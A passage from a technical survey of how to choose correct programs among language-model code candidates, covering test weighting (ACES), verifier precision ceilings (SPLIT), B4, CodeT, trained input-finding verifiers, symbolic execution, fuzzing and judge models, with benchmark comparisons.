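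Weighting the tests can improve the guarantee. The best weights are proportional to δ where it is positive and zero elsewhere. For example, if 60 of 100 tests have a δ of 0.7 and the other 40 have a δ of −0.3, the average is 0.3, and counting passes guarantees a probability of at least 0.44 of choosing a correct program over 50 wrong candidates. The best weights replace m δ̄² in the formula with the sum of δ² over the 60 helpful tests, which raises the guarantee above 0.9999.

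All this assumes that, once we know whether a candidate is correct, its results on different tests are independent. But generated tests often check the same behaviour, and a program with a particular mistake tends to pass every test that contains the same mistake. In an extreme case, 200 tests might be five copies each of 40 different tests. They would rank the candidates exactly as the 40 would, so the guarantee of 0.99 would no longer hold.

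Averaging over many tests also helps when comparing programs with each other. Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, compare two measures of how alike two programs are: the share of tests on which they agree, and a yes-or-no measure of whether they agree on all of them. They prove that with m tests, the signal-to-noise ratio (the squared mean divided by the variance) is at least m² times higher for the share. For two programs that agree on 80% of inputs, ten tests give a ratio of 40 for the share and 0.12 for the yes-or-no measure. This is an argument for MBR-exec's soft loss over its hard loss. But a precise measure of similarity may be a poor measure of correctness, since a wrong program can agree with a correct one on most inputs. In Menet and colleagues' experiments, the yes-or-no scores correlated slightly better with correctness,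 although the softer scores generally picked correct programs more often.

### Judging each test by the others

The best weights depend on δ, and calculating δ requires knowing which programs are correct. ACES estimates it from the pass matrix alone:

1. Set one test aside and rank the candidates by the remaining tests.
2. Find every pair in which one candidate passes the test set aside and the other fails it.
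3. Compute the share of pairs in which the passing candidate ranks higher, counting ties as half.

This share is the leave-one-out AUC (AUC stands for "area under the curve", a standard measure of ranking quality). Sun and colleagues prove that its expected value satisfies

AUC − ½ = [π(1 − π) / (p(1 − p))] · (A − ½) · δ

where π is the share of candidates that are correct and p is the share that pass the test. A is the probability that the remaining tests rank a random correct candidate above a random wrong one.

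The formula follows from considering which candidates in each pair are correct. If the passing candidate is correct and the failing one is wrong, the passing candidate ranks higher with probability A. If the passing candidate is wrong and the failing one is correct, the probability is 1 − A. If both are correct or both are wrong, it is ½. The AUC is therefore ½ plus (A − ½) times the probability of the first case minus that of the second. By Bayes' rule, this difference in probabilities is π(1 − π)δ / (p(1 − p)).

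Suppose 40% of candidates are correct and A is 0.8. If 90% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones pass a test, its expected AUC is about 0.67. Swapping the two pass rates changes δ from 0.6 to −0.6 and lowers the AUC to 0.31, so we can use the AUC to tell which test is misleading.

The simpler version of the method, ACES-C, gives each test the weight

w = max(0, AUC − ½) · p(1 − p)

Multiplying by p(1 − p) cancels the same term in the formula. The weight is then roughly proportional to δ, since A hardly changes when a single test is left out. Misleading tests get a weight of zero.

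This works only if the remaining tests rank candidates better than chance. If A were 0.3 in the example, the good test would have an AUC of 0.38 and the misleading one 0.63, so ACES-C would discard the good test and keep the misleading one. Sun and colleagues prove that A exceeds ½ whenever δ̄ is greater than 2√(ln 2 / m), or about 0.07 for 500 tests. Many individual tests can be misleading as long as the average is high enough. Using programs and tests from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, they found that this held for 83% of HumanEval tasks and 71% of MBPP tasks, excluding tasks where the candidates were all correct or all wrong.

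A second version, ACES-O, starts with equal weights and adjusts them step by step, recalculating the ranking each time. Sun and colleagues built a small matrix in which four of ten tests are strongly misleading. Counting passes leaves a wrong candidate tied for first place, and ACES-C identifies only two of the six helpful tests. ACES-O finds all six and ranks the three correct candidates above the five wrong ones. However, ACES-O is not guaranteed to recover from a bad start, and ACES-C did better on a harder set of LeetCode problems.

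### Why accuracy reaches a ceiling

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) introduces SPLIT, a method for dividing a budget between sampling and checking. In its basic model, a verifier accepts or rejects each candidate, and the system returns one of the accepted candidates at random. If the verifier accepts none, the attempt counts as a failure.

For a given task, let p be the probability that a candidate is correct. The verifier accepts a correct candidate with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f. Then:

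- a = τp is the probability that a candidate is correct and the verifier accepts it.
- s = a + f(1 − p) is the probability that the verifier accepts a candidate at all.

If candidates are independent, the verifier accepts at least one of N with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. Any accepted candidate is correct with probability a/s, however many others there are. The probability of returning a correct program is the product:

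S_N = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

For p = 0.3, τ = 0.95 and f = 0.1, a is 0.285 and s is 0.355. The probability of success is 0.29 with one candidate, 0.71 with five and 0.80 with twenty. From one candidate to twenty, the probability that the pool contains a correct candidate rises from 0.30 to 0.9992. More candidates can't raise the probability of success above the precision ceiling, a/s, which is 0.803 here. Choosing a random accepted candidate succeeds as often as taking the first one accepted, so in this model a system can stop sampling as soon as the verifier accepts a candidate.

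The ceiling can also be written as

a/s = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p) · (f/τ))

With a good verifier, reducing false positives helps more than accepting the few correct programs it still rejects. In the example, raising τ from 0.95 to 1 lifts the ceiling only to 0.81, while halving f to 0.05 lifts it to 0.89. Hard tasks have lower ceilings even with the same verifier. If only 5% of candidates are correct, the original values of τ and f give a ceiling of one third.

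For this reason, the formula has to be applied to each task separately and the results averaged. Iyengar gives an example from mathematics, in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, had an average success rate of 27% per attempt across 128 problems. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would give a coverage of 96%. Actual coverage was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

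Checking the same candidate several times doesn't always raise the ceiling. Rerunning a test suite that always gives the same result changes nothing. A model used as a judge may give different verdicts on the same candidate, so a system can call it several times and go with the majority. Iyengar proves that majority voting lowers the ceiling exactly when it increases the acceptance rate of wrong candidates by a larger factor than that of correct ones.

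In one of Iyengar's examples, 40% of candidates are correct. Among the wrong candidates, 60% have a 75% chance of being accepted on each call to the judge, and the rest have a 5% chance. A single call therefore accepts 47% of wrong candidates, but a majority vote over very many calls accepts 60%. If the judge always accepts 90% of the correct candidates and never accepts the other 10%, the extra calls lower the ceiling from 0.56 to 0.50. If it instead accepts each correct candidate 60% of the time, a majority vote over very many calls accepts them all, and the ceiling rises from 0.46 to 0.53.

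### Choosing the highest score

Many systems return the candidate with the highest score, such as the number of tests passed, instead of a random accepted one. As the number of candidates grows, the success rate then approaches the fraction of top-scoring programs that are correct, which can be higher or lower than a/s.

To see the difference, suppose the verifier in the coding example gives each candidate a high, medium or low score, and accepts the high and medium ones. In case A, 15% of all candidates are correct with a high score and 1% are wrong with a high score. In case B, both figures are 5%. The medium scores make up the difference, so in both cases the verifier still accepts 95% of correct and 10% of wrong candidates. Iyengar's formula for top-score selection gives these probabilities of success:

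| Candidates | Random accepted candidate | Top score, case A | Top score, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| No limit | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.50 |

In case B, increasing the number of candidates from five to twenty makes the result worse. A larger pool is more likely to contain a high-scoring candidate, but half of the high-scoring candidates are wrong, while most medium-scoring ones are correct. This can happen when generated tests contain a mistake that some of the programs share.

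These formulas require each candidate's score to be independent of the others. They apply when the score is the number of tests passed from a fixed set, but not to CodeT, whose score depends on how many other candidates behave the same way.

### B4 and the most probable group

Given a pass matrix, B4 looks for the most probable labeling of the candidates and tests as right or wrong. With n candidates and m tests, there are 2^(n+m) possible labelings. Chen's assumption that correct programs pass exactly the right tests rules out most of them, because all the correct programs must then belong to the same consensus set, and the right tests must be the ones that this set passes. B4 also treats all members of a set alike, which leaves one labeling per set.

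Each hypothesis involves four unknown rates: the share of correct programs, the share of right tests, and the rates at which wrong programs pass right tests and wrong tests. B4 doesn't fix these rates in advance but averages over their possible values, weighted by a prior, which is a distribution that describes how plausible each value is. The result is a product of four Beta functions, where

B(u, v) = ∫₀¹ t^(u−1) (1 − t)^(v−1) dt

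Chen chose the priors partly from data. On HumanEval, wrong programs from five models seldom passed wrong tests, since that usually requires the program and the test to share a mistake. Their pass rate on right tests varied widely. B4's prior for the first rate is therefore concentrated near zero, and its prior for the second is uniform. Its other two priors favour large consensus sets, as CodeT does.

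In the squaring example, either the two squaring programs are correct or the doubling program is. The table compares these two hypotheses, with both of B4's adjustable settings at 10.

| Quantity | If squaring is correct | If doubling is correct | Factor in favour of squaring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs' passes on right tests | 2 of 3 | 4 of 6 | 8.75 |
| Wrong programs' passes on wrong tests | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 6 |
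| Correct programs | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 5.5 |
| Right tests | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 |

Multiplying the factors makes the squaring hypothesis about 289 times as probable as the doubling hypothesis, partly because the doubling hypothesis requires two wrong programs to pass the same wrong test.

B4 is close to optimal only if its priors and other assumptions are roughly correct. Cai calculated the exact probability for each candidate program to test whether scoring whole groups instead of single programs affects the choice. With B4's default settings, this changed none of 6,456 comparisons, so more exact arithmetic is unlikely to help. Better priors or tests might help. Menet and colleagues report that simply counting the tests each program passes outperformed B4.

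Chen also proves results for simpler rules when the tests stay fixed and the number of candidates grows. If the rule is to choose the program that passes the most tests, each extra wrong program might match or beat the correct ones. If the chance of that is 1% per program, the probability that none does is 90% with ten wrong programs, 37% with a hundred and almost zero with a thousand. Chen's proof counts ties as failures. If every test is right, a wrong program can at most tie with a correct one, and a random choice among the tied programs may still usually be correct. But if some tests are wrong, a wrong program can pass more tests than any correct one and be chosen.

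CodeT can improve with more candidates because each group's share of the pool settles at a fixed value. Suppose 20% of programs are correct and pass six tests, while 10% share a mistake and pass nine. The correct group wins because it scores 0.20 × 6 = 1.2, while the wrong group scores 0.10 × 9 = 0.9. If 15% share the mistake, the wrong group scores 1.35, and drawing more candidates makes CodeT more likely to choose it.

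### When programs and tests share a misreading

In the earlier example of counting days between dates, seven of ten candidates and 14 of 20 tests leave out one day. The six correct tests each have a δ of 1 and the 14 wrong ones each have a δ of −1, so δ̄ is −0.4. Choosing the candidate that passes the most tests therefore selects a wrong one, and adding more tests in the same proportion doesn't help.

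The more elaborate methods fail too. Whichever test ACES sets aside, the other 19 rank the seven wrong programs first. Each right test therefore gets an AUC of 0 and each wrong test an AUC of 1, so ACES-C gives all the weight to the wrong tests. B4 also selects the misreading, because it assumes that wrong programs rarely pass wrong tests. Accepting the three correct programs would imply 98 such passes (14 by each of the other seven programs), while accepting the misreading would imply only 18. In SPLIT's model, a verifier that accepts any program passing more than half the tests would have τ = 0 and f = 1, so its precision ceiling would be zero even though three of the ten candidates are correct.

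Programs and tests written in separate model calls can still share a misreading of the task, and average error rates don't show whether they do. One model might misread each task in 20% of its draws, while another misreads the same fifth of the tasks every time. For both models, an average of 20% of programs and 20% of tests are wrong. With enough draws, the majority is right on every task for the first model, but the second still fails on a fifth of them.

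SPLIT can allow for this by estimating p, τ and f separately for each task, but that requires a sample of tasks with known answers. Chen acknowledges that misreading a task can make wrong programs more likely to pass wrong tests, but does not measure how often this happens.

No rule that uses only the pass matrix can reliably choose a correct program in every setting. Cai proves this with two imaginary worlds that produce pass matrices with exactly the same probabilities. In the first, there are two tests, both right, and 96% of programs are correct. In the second, both tests are wrong, about 1% of programs are correct, and the wrong programs pass each test 99% of the time. In both worlds, 97% of programs pass both tests and 1% fail both. A rule that chooses a program passing both tests is nearly always right in the first world and always wrong in the second. With a large pool, no rule can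 guarantee a success rate above about 49% in both. B4's default priors give the second world a very low probability, but the matrix contains no evidence for that.

Extra information about the task can separate the two cases. Menet and colleagues estimated how much is missing by having Qwen3-235B, an open model from 2025, revise its programs over ten rounds, using either the benchmark's grading tests or tests it wrote itself. Final accuracy was higher with the grading tests than with its own, by about 31 points on BigCodeBenchHard, a set of tasks that use many software libraries, and by 16 points on a set of quantum-programming tasks. There was almost no difference on LeetCode problems, whose descriptions usually include worked examples. These figures are for revising programs rather than choosing among them, and they depend on how well a model writes tests. Two other models improved very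 little with their own tests.

Menet and colleagues then added a description of the grading tests, including example inputs and outputs, to the quantum-programming tasks. The gain from revising with tests that Qwen3-235B wrote itself rose from 3.2 to 7.1 points.

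## Experiments that rank the same candidates by different methods

If two selection methods each sample their own candidates, the better result may come from a luckier sample. Researchers can rule this out by applying every method to the same pool. Every method then has the same coverage, so any difference in the accuracy of the selected programs comes from the ranking rule or from the tests and inputs it uses.

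### CodeT and output clustering in 2022

Chen and colleagues tested CodeT on three OpenAI Codex models and two open models, InCoder and CodeGen. Each model wrote 100 candidates per task on HumanEval and MBPP, along with its own tests. The researchers also ranked the same candidates with their version of AlphaCode's output clustering, using the same test inputs. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved with one program.

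| Model | HumanEval: greedy | Clustering | CodeT | MBPP: greedy | Clustering | CodeT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-cushman-001 | 33.5 | 39.6 | 44.5 | 45.9 | 51.5 | 55.4 |
| code-davinci-001 | 39.0 | 41.6 | 50.2 | 51.8 | 56.2 | 61.9 |
| code-davinci-002 | 47.0 | 55.1 | 65.8 | 58.1 | 62.0 | 67.7 |
| InCoder | 16.4 | 17.7 | 20.6 | 21.3 | 26.7 | 34.4 |
| CodeGen | 29.7 | 27.3 | 36.7 | 42.4 | 41.0 | 49.5 |

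CodeT beat clustering in all ten comparisons, by 2.9 to 10.7 points. Since both methods used the same candidates and inputs, most of this difference must come from the expected outputs. The gains over greedy decoding are harder to interpret because the greedy program is not one of the candidates. With CodeGen, clustering did worse than the greedy program on both benchmarks.

The ranking sometimes changes when a user can submit ten programs and needs only one to be correct. In that setting, clustering beat CodeT on both benchmarks when CodeGen wrote the programs (64.4% to 59.3% on HumanEval and 73.6% to 68.5% on MBPP), and narrowly beat it on MBPP when code-cushman-001 did (73.3% to 72.7%). One possible reason is that CodeGen wrote only about 56 valid tests per HumanEval task, while the other models wrote around 400. With few tests, many different programs pass exactly the same ones, and CodeT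 submits only one program from each such group. Clustering can still separate programs that fail the same test with different outputs.

Chen and colleagues also kept each model's candidates but replaced the model's own tests with tests from code-davinci-002. CodeT's accuracy with CodeGen's candidates rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on HumanEval, and with InCoder's from 34.4% to 50.3% on MBPP. The two weaker Codex models gained only 1.8 to 4.3 points. So a weak model's candidates can include many correct programs that its own tests fail to identify.

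On harder problems, CodeT closed less of the gap between greedy accuracy and coverage. With code-davinci-002, it raised accuracy from 27.2% to 34.6% on introductory APPS problems, using 50 candidates per problem, and from 0.7% to 2.1% on CodeContests, using 1,000. The CodeContests gain amounts to two or three of 165 problems. CodeT closed about 42% of the gap on HumanEval, 36% on MBPP, 23% on introductory APPS and 11% on CodeContests.

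### What one public example adds

CodeT had no example inputs and outputs in these experiments. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues added one example input and output to each APPS and CodeContests problem. They could then discard candidates that failed the example, either before running CodeT or instead of running it.

| Problems | Greedy | CodeT | Filter by the example | Filter, then CodeT |
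|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, introductory | 29.3% | 47.3% | 43.6% | 49.6% |
| APPS, interview | 6.4% | 14.3% | 13.3% | 16.1% |
| APPS, competition | 2.5% | 6.2% | 7.0% | 7.9% |
| CodeContests | 1.0% | 3.2% | 9.9% | 9.6% |

On CodeContests, one reliable test helped three times as much as all the generated tests, and running CodeT on the candidates that passed it added no further improvement. Chen and colleagues checked the failures by hand and attributed them to poor generated tests. On introductory APPS problems, where the model wrote better tests, CodeT still added six points after the filter. A fair comparison of ranking methods therefore has to give every method the same public examples, which some later studies do not do.

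### Weighting the tests with ACES

Sun and colleagues compared the methods in the table below on the same set of pass matrices. For each task, the methods ranked about 200 candidates using about 500 tests, all written by GPT-3.5-Turbo for an earlier project. Counting passes weights all tests equally, while ACES-C calculates the weights in one step and ACES-O adjusts them repeatedly.

| Method | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP |
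|---|---|---|---|
| A random candidate | 68.38% | 58.75% | 66.80% |
| MBR-exec | 72.96% | 62.12% | 70.79% |
| CodeT | 78.05% | 67.87% | 71.90% |
| Counting passes | 80.49% | 69.51% | 68.62% |
| ACES-C | 82.93% | 71.34% | 71.19% |
| ACES-O | 84.15% | 74.39% | 72.37% |
| DS³ | 81.71% | 72.56% | 75.88% |
| ACES-C with DS³ | 85.37% | 77.44% | 76.11% |

ACES-O did best among the methods that only run the code. It also beat a single attempt by GPT-4, a much stronger model, which solved 81.48%, 70.52% and 71.26% of the three sets. On HumanEval, ACES-O solved six more of the 164 tasks than counting passes did. Sun and colleagues changed its settings between benchmarks, including the size of its learning steps and the number of candidates it considered, so its scores may be somewhat inflated. ACES-C has no settings to adjust, and it still beat counting passes by 1.8 to 2.6 points on all three sets.

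DS³ uses information that the pass matrix doesn't contain. It cleans up the candidates and tests, rates the code's style and complexity without running it, and favours programs whose outputs agree with those of other well-rated programs. Combining it with ACES-C gave the best results on HumanEval and HumanEval+, so the two methods seem to catch partly different errors.

To find where the gains on MBPP came from, Sun and colleagues grouped the tasks by how helpful their tests were on average. When most tests were helpful, every method solved at least 97% of the tasks. On the 14 tasks with the most misleading tests, no method solved more than one. The methods differed mainly on the 89 tasks in between, where ACES-O solved 52, ACES-C 46 and counting passes 35. Most of ACES-C's advantage came from giving good tests more weight. Discarding the tests it identified as misleading and weighting the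 rest equally gained at most 0.7 points over counting passes.

Results on harder problems were less favourable to ACES-O. Sun and colleagues used three open models from 2024 to write candidates and tests for LeetCodeDataset, a collection of problems from the LeetCode site.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random candidate | 14.64% | 20.54% | 20.68% |
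| Counting passes | 14.04% | 23.25% | 17.11% |
| ACES-C | 17.54% | 28.07% | 25.00% |
| ACES-O | 15.35% | 21.49% | 19.74% |

Counting passes did worse than choosing at random with two of the three models, as the mathematical analysis predicts when misleading tests outweigh helpful ones. ACES-C was now the best method for every model. ACES-O did worse than counting passes with one model and worse than random choice with another.

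When a method can submit several programs, its score depends on how researchers implement it. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, allowing CodeT five programs instead of one raised its score on HumanEval only from 78.05% to 78.30%, while five random candidates reached 83.15%. CodeT's five choices probably came from the same consensus set and so shared the same mistakes. The original CodeT takes one program from each of the best sets. Submitting ten programs from code-davinci-002 instead of one raised its score from 65.8% to 86.6%.

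### Training a model to find discriminating inputs

Comparing candidates without expected outputs helps only if the inputs make correct and wrong programs behave differently. Ma and colleagues found that random inputs often don't. On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), voting on 16 of the benchmark's own test inputs selected correct programs more often than voting on 64 random ones. Their Agentic Verifier, published in February 2026, is a model trained to search for inputs that reveal these differences.

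The verifier receives a problem and two candidate programs. Over several turns, it can run the programs on inputs it chooses and check whether an input obeys the problem's rules. It then writes a short program, called an input generator, that produces a test input. The verifier doesn't have to work out the correct output or decide which candidate is right.

Ma and colleagues trained it in three stages:

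1. They collected contest problems and had Qwen3-30B, an open model from 2025, write candidates for them. They then formed pairs of candidates that gave different outputs on at least one known test, so that every pair had a discriminating input to find.
2. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, attempted the search many times. They kept about 60,000 successful attempts and trained a 30-billion-parameter model to imitate them.
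3. They improved this model with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training makes the behaviour that earned higher rewards more likely. This stage used 10,000 difficult cases, including pairs that very few inputs could separate.

The reward for an input x and candidates a and b was

- r(x) = −1 if x broke the problem's rules or the verifier produced no generator,
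- r(x) = 0 if x was valid but a and b gave the same output,
- r(x) = 1 if x was valid and their outputs differed.

The penalty matters because invalid inputs can make even two correct programs disagree. During training, the share of discriminating inputs rose on held-out problems and the share of invalid ones fell.

To choose from a pool of candidates, the system repeatedly picks two at random and prompts the verifier for an input on which their outputs differ. It then runs every candidate on all the collected inputs and returns the one whose output most often matches the most common output.

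Ma and colleagues compared the methods on pools of 64 candidates written by either Qwen3-30B or Qwen3-235B. Each method that ran code could use 512 tests or inputs per problem. Qwen3-30B generated all of these except the verifier's inputs, even when the larger model had written the candidates. CodeRM, an earlier method, relies on large numbers of generated tests with expected outputs. For "random inputs", a model writes input generators without seeing the candidates, and the system chooses by the same votes as with the verifier. The reward model, a general-purpose scorer with 8 billion parameters, rates each program without running it. Each cell gives selected accuracy in percent for the 30B pool, then for the 235B pool.

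| Method | USACO | LiveCodeBench | OJBench | ICPC-Eval | CodeForces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random candidate | 62.8 / 75.4 | 66.2 / 74.7 | 28.9 / 37.1 | 16.6 / 23.6 | 33.2 / 39.7 |
| Reward model | 61.9 / 73.6 | 68.0 / 74.9 | 29.3 / 34.9 | 13.6 / 22.0 | 32.8 / 34.4 |
| MBR-exec, hard | 68.5 / 79.2 | 69.2 / 77.7 | 32.4 / 39.6 | 19.8 / 27.4 | 33.7 / 42.2 |
| MBR-exec, soft | 69.6 / 80.3 | 70.0 / 78.5 | 31.8 / 41.4 | 20.5 / 26.4 | 41.8 / 45.4 |
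| CodeT | 69.8 / 80.4 | 70.5 / 79.2 | 32.1 / 40.6 | 21.3 / 27.4 | 40.1 / 46.9 |
| CodeRM | 68.4 / 77.5 | 71.4 / 80.3 | 31.3 / 39.5 | 18.5 / 27.1 | 42.3 / 45.1 |
| Random inputs | 70.2 / 82.2 | 70.4 / 78.9 | 34.1 / 44.2 | 22.2 / 29.7 | 40.1 / 45.4 |
| Agentic Verifier | 74.5 / 84.1 | 73.7 / 82.9 | 34.9 / 48.6 | 25.8 / 31.2 | 46.4 / 50.9 |

The verifier was best in all ten comparisons. It beat a random candidate by 6.0 to 13.2 points and random inputs by 0.8 to 6.3. The verifier and random inputs use the same voting rule, so the second difference measures the value of better inputs. The CodeForces set is the weakest evidence. It has only 64 problems, so one problem changes the score by 1.6 points, and Ma and colleagues built its grading tests with the procedure they had used for the verifier's training data.

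Expected outputs gave no clear advantage, unlike in the 2022 experiments. Random inputs beat CodeT in six of the ten comparisons and tied in one. This fits Ma and colleagues' argument that a model can easily write an input generator for a contest problem but often gets the expected outputs wrong. The soft version of MBR-exec beat the hard version in eight comparisons. With hundreds of inputs, two programs that mostly agree are likely to differ on at least one, and the hard version then treats them as completely different.

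The reward model lowered accuracy in seven of the ten comparisons, by as much as 5.3 points. It scored complicated programs from much larger models, so this is evidence only against one small general-purpose scorer.

Ma and colleagues also had ordinary Qwen3 models search for discriminating inputs in the same way, to see whether the verifier's training was necessary. With 64 inputs and the 235B pool, accuracy on OJBench rose from 37.1% to 43.3% with the ordinary 30B model and 43.2% with the 235B model. The trained verifier, also a 30B model, raised it to 47.3%.

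### Comparing programs without more model calls

A selection system can find inputs with standard software-testing tools instead of asking a model for them. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses symbolic execution, which leaves a program's input unspecified and records the conditions that lead to each path through the code, such as "x is negative". A constraint solver then looks for input values that satisfy those conditions and make two candidates behave differently.

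The method, SEP, works as follows:

1. Discard candidates that fail the public examples.
2. Start a group with the first remaining candidate as its representative.
3. Compare each further candidate with the representatives of the existing groups, starting with the largest group. If the solver finds no difference within a time limit, the candidate joins that group. If it differs from every representative, it starts a new group.
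4. Return the representative of the largest group.

One LiveCodeBench problem asks for the largest product of any non-empty selection from a list of numbers. All ten candidates passed the public tests, but the solver found an input, the list 0, 0, −1, for which one candidate returned 0, the correct answer, and another returned 1. Comparing the rest produced four groups, and the largest contained seven candidates, all correct.

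Cho and colleagues tested SEP with seven open models of 4 to 20 billion parameters, drawing ten candidates per task. Their LiveCodeBench results cover 438 problems that ask for a function, because the tool can't handle programs that read raw text input. The table shows averages over the seven models. SRank, the clustering method described earlier, used the same generated tests as CodeT.

| Method | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
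|---|---|---|
| A random candidate | 75.4% | 56.5% |
| The generating model picks one | 76.1% | 56.9% |
| Similarity of the program text (embeddings) | 77.6% | 58.7% |
| CodeT | 79.3% | 61.1% |
| SRank | 79.8% | 61.3% |
| SEP without public examples | 78.1% | 60.7% |
| SEP | 82.6% | 64.7% |
| Coverage | 87.3% | 70.4% |

Only SEP discarded candidates that failed the public examples, so its lead over CodeT and SRank is not a fair measure of symbolic execution. Without this filter, SEP's average is below theirs on both benchmarks, but only by about two points or less, and SEP uses no generated tests. The filter removes groups of programs that share the same mistake. Across all seven models on LiveCodeBench, it cut the number of tasks where the largest group was mostly wrong from 151 to 78. CodeT and SRank would probably improve with the filter too, as CodeT did on APPS.

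The solver can run out of time before finding a difference between two programs. It hasn't proved them equivalent, so a wrong program can join a correct group. Cho and colleagues found that in 5.6% of cases with at least two correct candidates, the largest group either was mostly wrong or contained a correct program but had a wrong representative.

*Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses fuzzing instead. A fuzzer runs a program on a stream of altered inputs and keeps those that reach parts of the code that earlier inputs had not. Their method, DiffCodeGen, fuzzes one candidate for a minute, then runs all the others on the inputs the fuzzer kept. The distance between two candidates is the share of inputs on which they behave differently. DiffCodeGen divides the pool into two clusters by these distances and returns the most central program of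 the larger cluster. With only one cluster, the method would be the same as the soft form of MBR-exec.

DiffCodeGen needs no further model calls to choose among candidates that are complete programs reading text input. If the candidates are functions, it makes one call to generate a short program that turns the fuzzer's random bytes into suitable arguments.

He and colleagues compared it, without public tests, with two methods that use a model to help choose a program. In their version of majority voting, the model writes tests and the system picks the program with the most agreement. SkyCoder, a variant of S*, has the model generate inputs and compares candidates in pairs. Each method used 18 samples per problem on a 2024 release of LiveCodeBench.

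| Method | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 14B | 32B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 29.4% | 44.8% | 47.4% | 40.9% |
| Majority voting | 37.5% | 50.8% | 45.5% | 46.6% |
| SkyCoder | 35.6% | 46.1% | 44.2% | 47.7% |
| DiffCodeGen | 38.9% | 47.9% | 54.0% | 54.4% |

DiffCodeGen was best in three of these four columns and with three smaller Qwen models, but majority voting beat it by 2.9 points with the 14B model. He and colleagues ran this comparison only once. When they repeated DiffCodeGen three times with other models on a later release, its results varied by less than one point, so the larger differences are probably real. Gains were smaller with a stronger model, GPT-5 nano, which rose from 88.5% to 91.2% on the first release and from 82.5% to 87.1% on the later one.

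### Model probabilities and trained judges

Selectors that don't run the code rely on the model's probabilities or on another model's opinion. Coder-Reviewer adds two log-probabilities:

score(y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x | y)

The first term measures how likely the model is to write program y for task description x. The second measures how likely it is to reproduce the description from the program, which should favour programs that reflect all the details of the description.

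*Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared this score with execution and trained judges on the same pools of candidates. Verilog is a language for describing digital circuits, and models have seen much less of it than Python. The tests are testbenches, programs that send signals to a circuit and check its response. Nine models wrote ten candidates for each of 156 problems in VerilogEval-v2 and 56 in ResBench.

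Probabilities were available for only six of the nine models. The greedy programs from these six solved an average of 41.8% of VerilogEval-v2 problems and 45.5% of ResBench problems. Choosing by average log-probability lowered this to 35.5% and 39.9%, and Coder-Reviewer did no better. On HumanEval in 2021, a similar ranking raised the accuracy of Codex-S by about seven points, but over a random sample rather than the greedy program. The Verilog candidates were sampled at high temperature and may have been worse on average than the greedy program. In both cases, ranking by probability fell far short of choosing a correct program whenever the pool contained one.

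The other methods worked with all nine models, and the table gives averages.

| Method | VerilogEval-v2 | ResBench |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy program | 53.99% | 53.18% |
| Similarity of program and task (CodeRank) | 54.13% | 57.54% |
| CodeT, with each model's own tests | 54.70% | 58.73% |
| CodeT, with tests from GPT-5 | 59.19% | 63.29% |
| Trained judge with 7 billion parameters | 58.47% | 59.52% |
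| EAHC (judge and tests) | 65.10% | 68.25% |
| Coverage | 71.30% | 77.78% |

As in the 2022 experiments, CodeT did better when a stronger model wrote the tests. The trained judge came close on VerilogEval-v2 without running anything, but its verdicts could be inconsistent. It once approved one counter circuit and rejected another for supposed timing problems, although the two behaved identically.

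Yang and colleagues designed EAHC to prevent such contradictions from affecting the choice between groups. It first groups candidates that have the same test results. A group's score is 0.6 times the share of tests it passes plus 0.4 times the highest rating the judge gives any member. EAHC then returns the winning group's highest-rated member. The judge is a 4-billion-parameter model that they trained on 47,000 examples of correct verdicts about Verilog programs. The judge alone reached 62.77% and 63.10% on the two benchmarks, and tests alone reached 57.98% and 62.50%, so combining them helped on both. EAHC's lead over the other methods also reflects the judge's specialised training, which the original CodeT did not need.

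A judge can also take execution results as input. Sun and colleagues describe LEVER, introduced in 2023, as a trained verifier that uses features of both the code and its execution. None of the experiments by Sun, Ma, Cho, Yang and their colleagues included LEVER, so they don't show how it compares with newer methods. Yang and colleagues did show their judge the test results before it rated a program. This lowered accuracy because the judge tended to agree with the test results, even when the tests had missed an error.

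On VerilogEval-v2, every selector scored lower than greedy decoding for GPT-5, the strongest model. GPT-5's greedy program was correct on 85.90% of the problems, while the selectors ranged from 78.21% for CodeT to 84.62% for CodeRank. The sampled pools contained a correct program for 92.31% of the problems, but the selectors often failed to pick it. Switching from a greedy program to a sampled pool with an unreliable selector can therefore replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

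### Cost, other generators and correctness beyond the tests

Comparisons on a fixed pool leave out the computation used to generate the candidates, and often the computation used to choose among them. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, every method that ran code had the same limit of 512 tests or inputs, but the methods used very different amounts of computation. The Agentic Verifier needs a separate search, with several turns, for each input. In contrast, one model call can write a random generator that supplies many inputs, and in a preliminary experiment, eight generators produced 64. The accuracy table therefore can't show whether the verifier's searches improve accuracy more than using the same computation to sample more candidates.

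He and colleagues measured token use and running time. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, DiffCodeGen used 1.1 million input tokens for the whole benchmark, compared with 6.9 million for majority voting and 27.2 million for SkyCoder. It took 47 minutes, while majority voting took 2.7 hours.

In Cho and colleagues' experiments on HumanEval+, SEP took 21 minutes on an ordinary desktop processor, averaged over seven models, while generating CodeT's tests took over three hours on a much more expensive graphics processor. Most of the average for CodeT comes from two Qwen3 models, which took nine to eleven hours each to write their tests. For three of the seven models, writing the tests was faster than running SEP.

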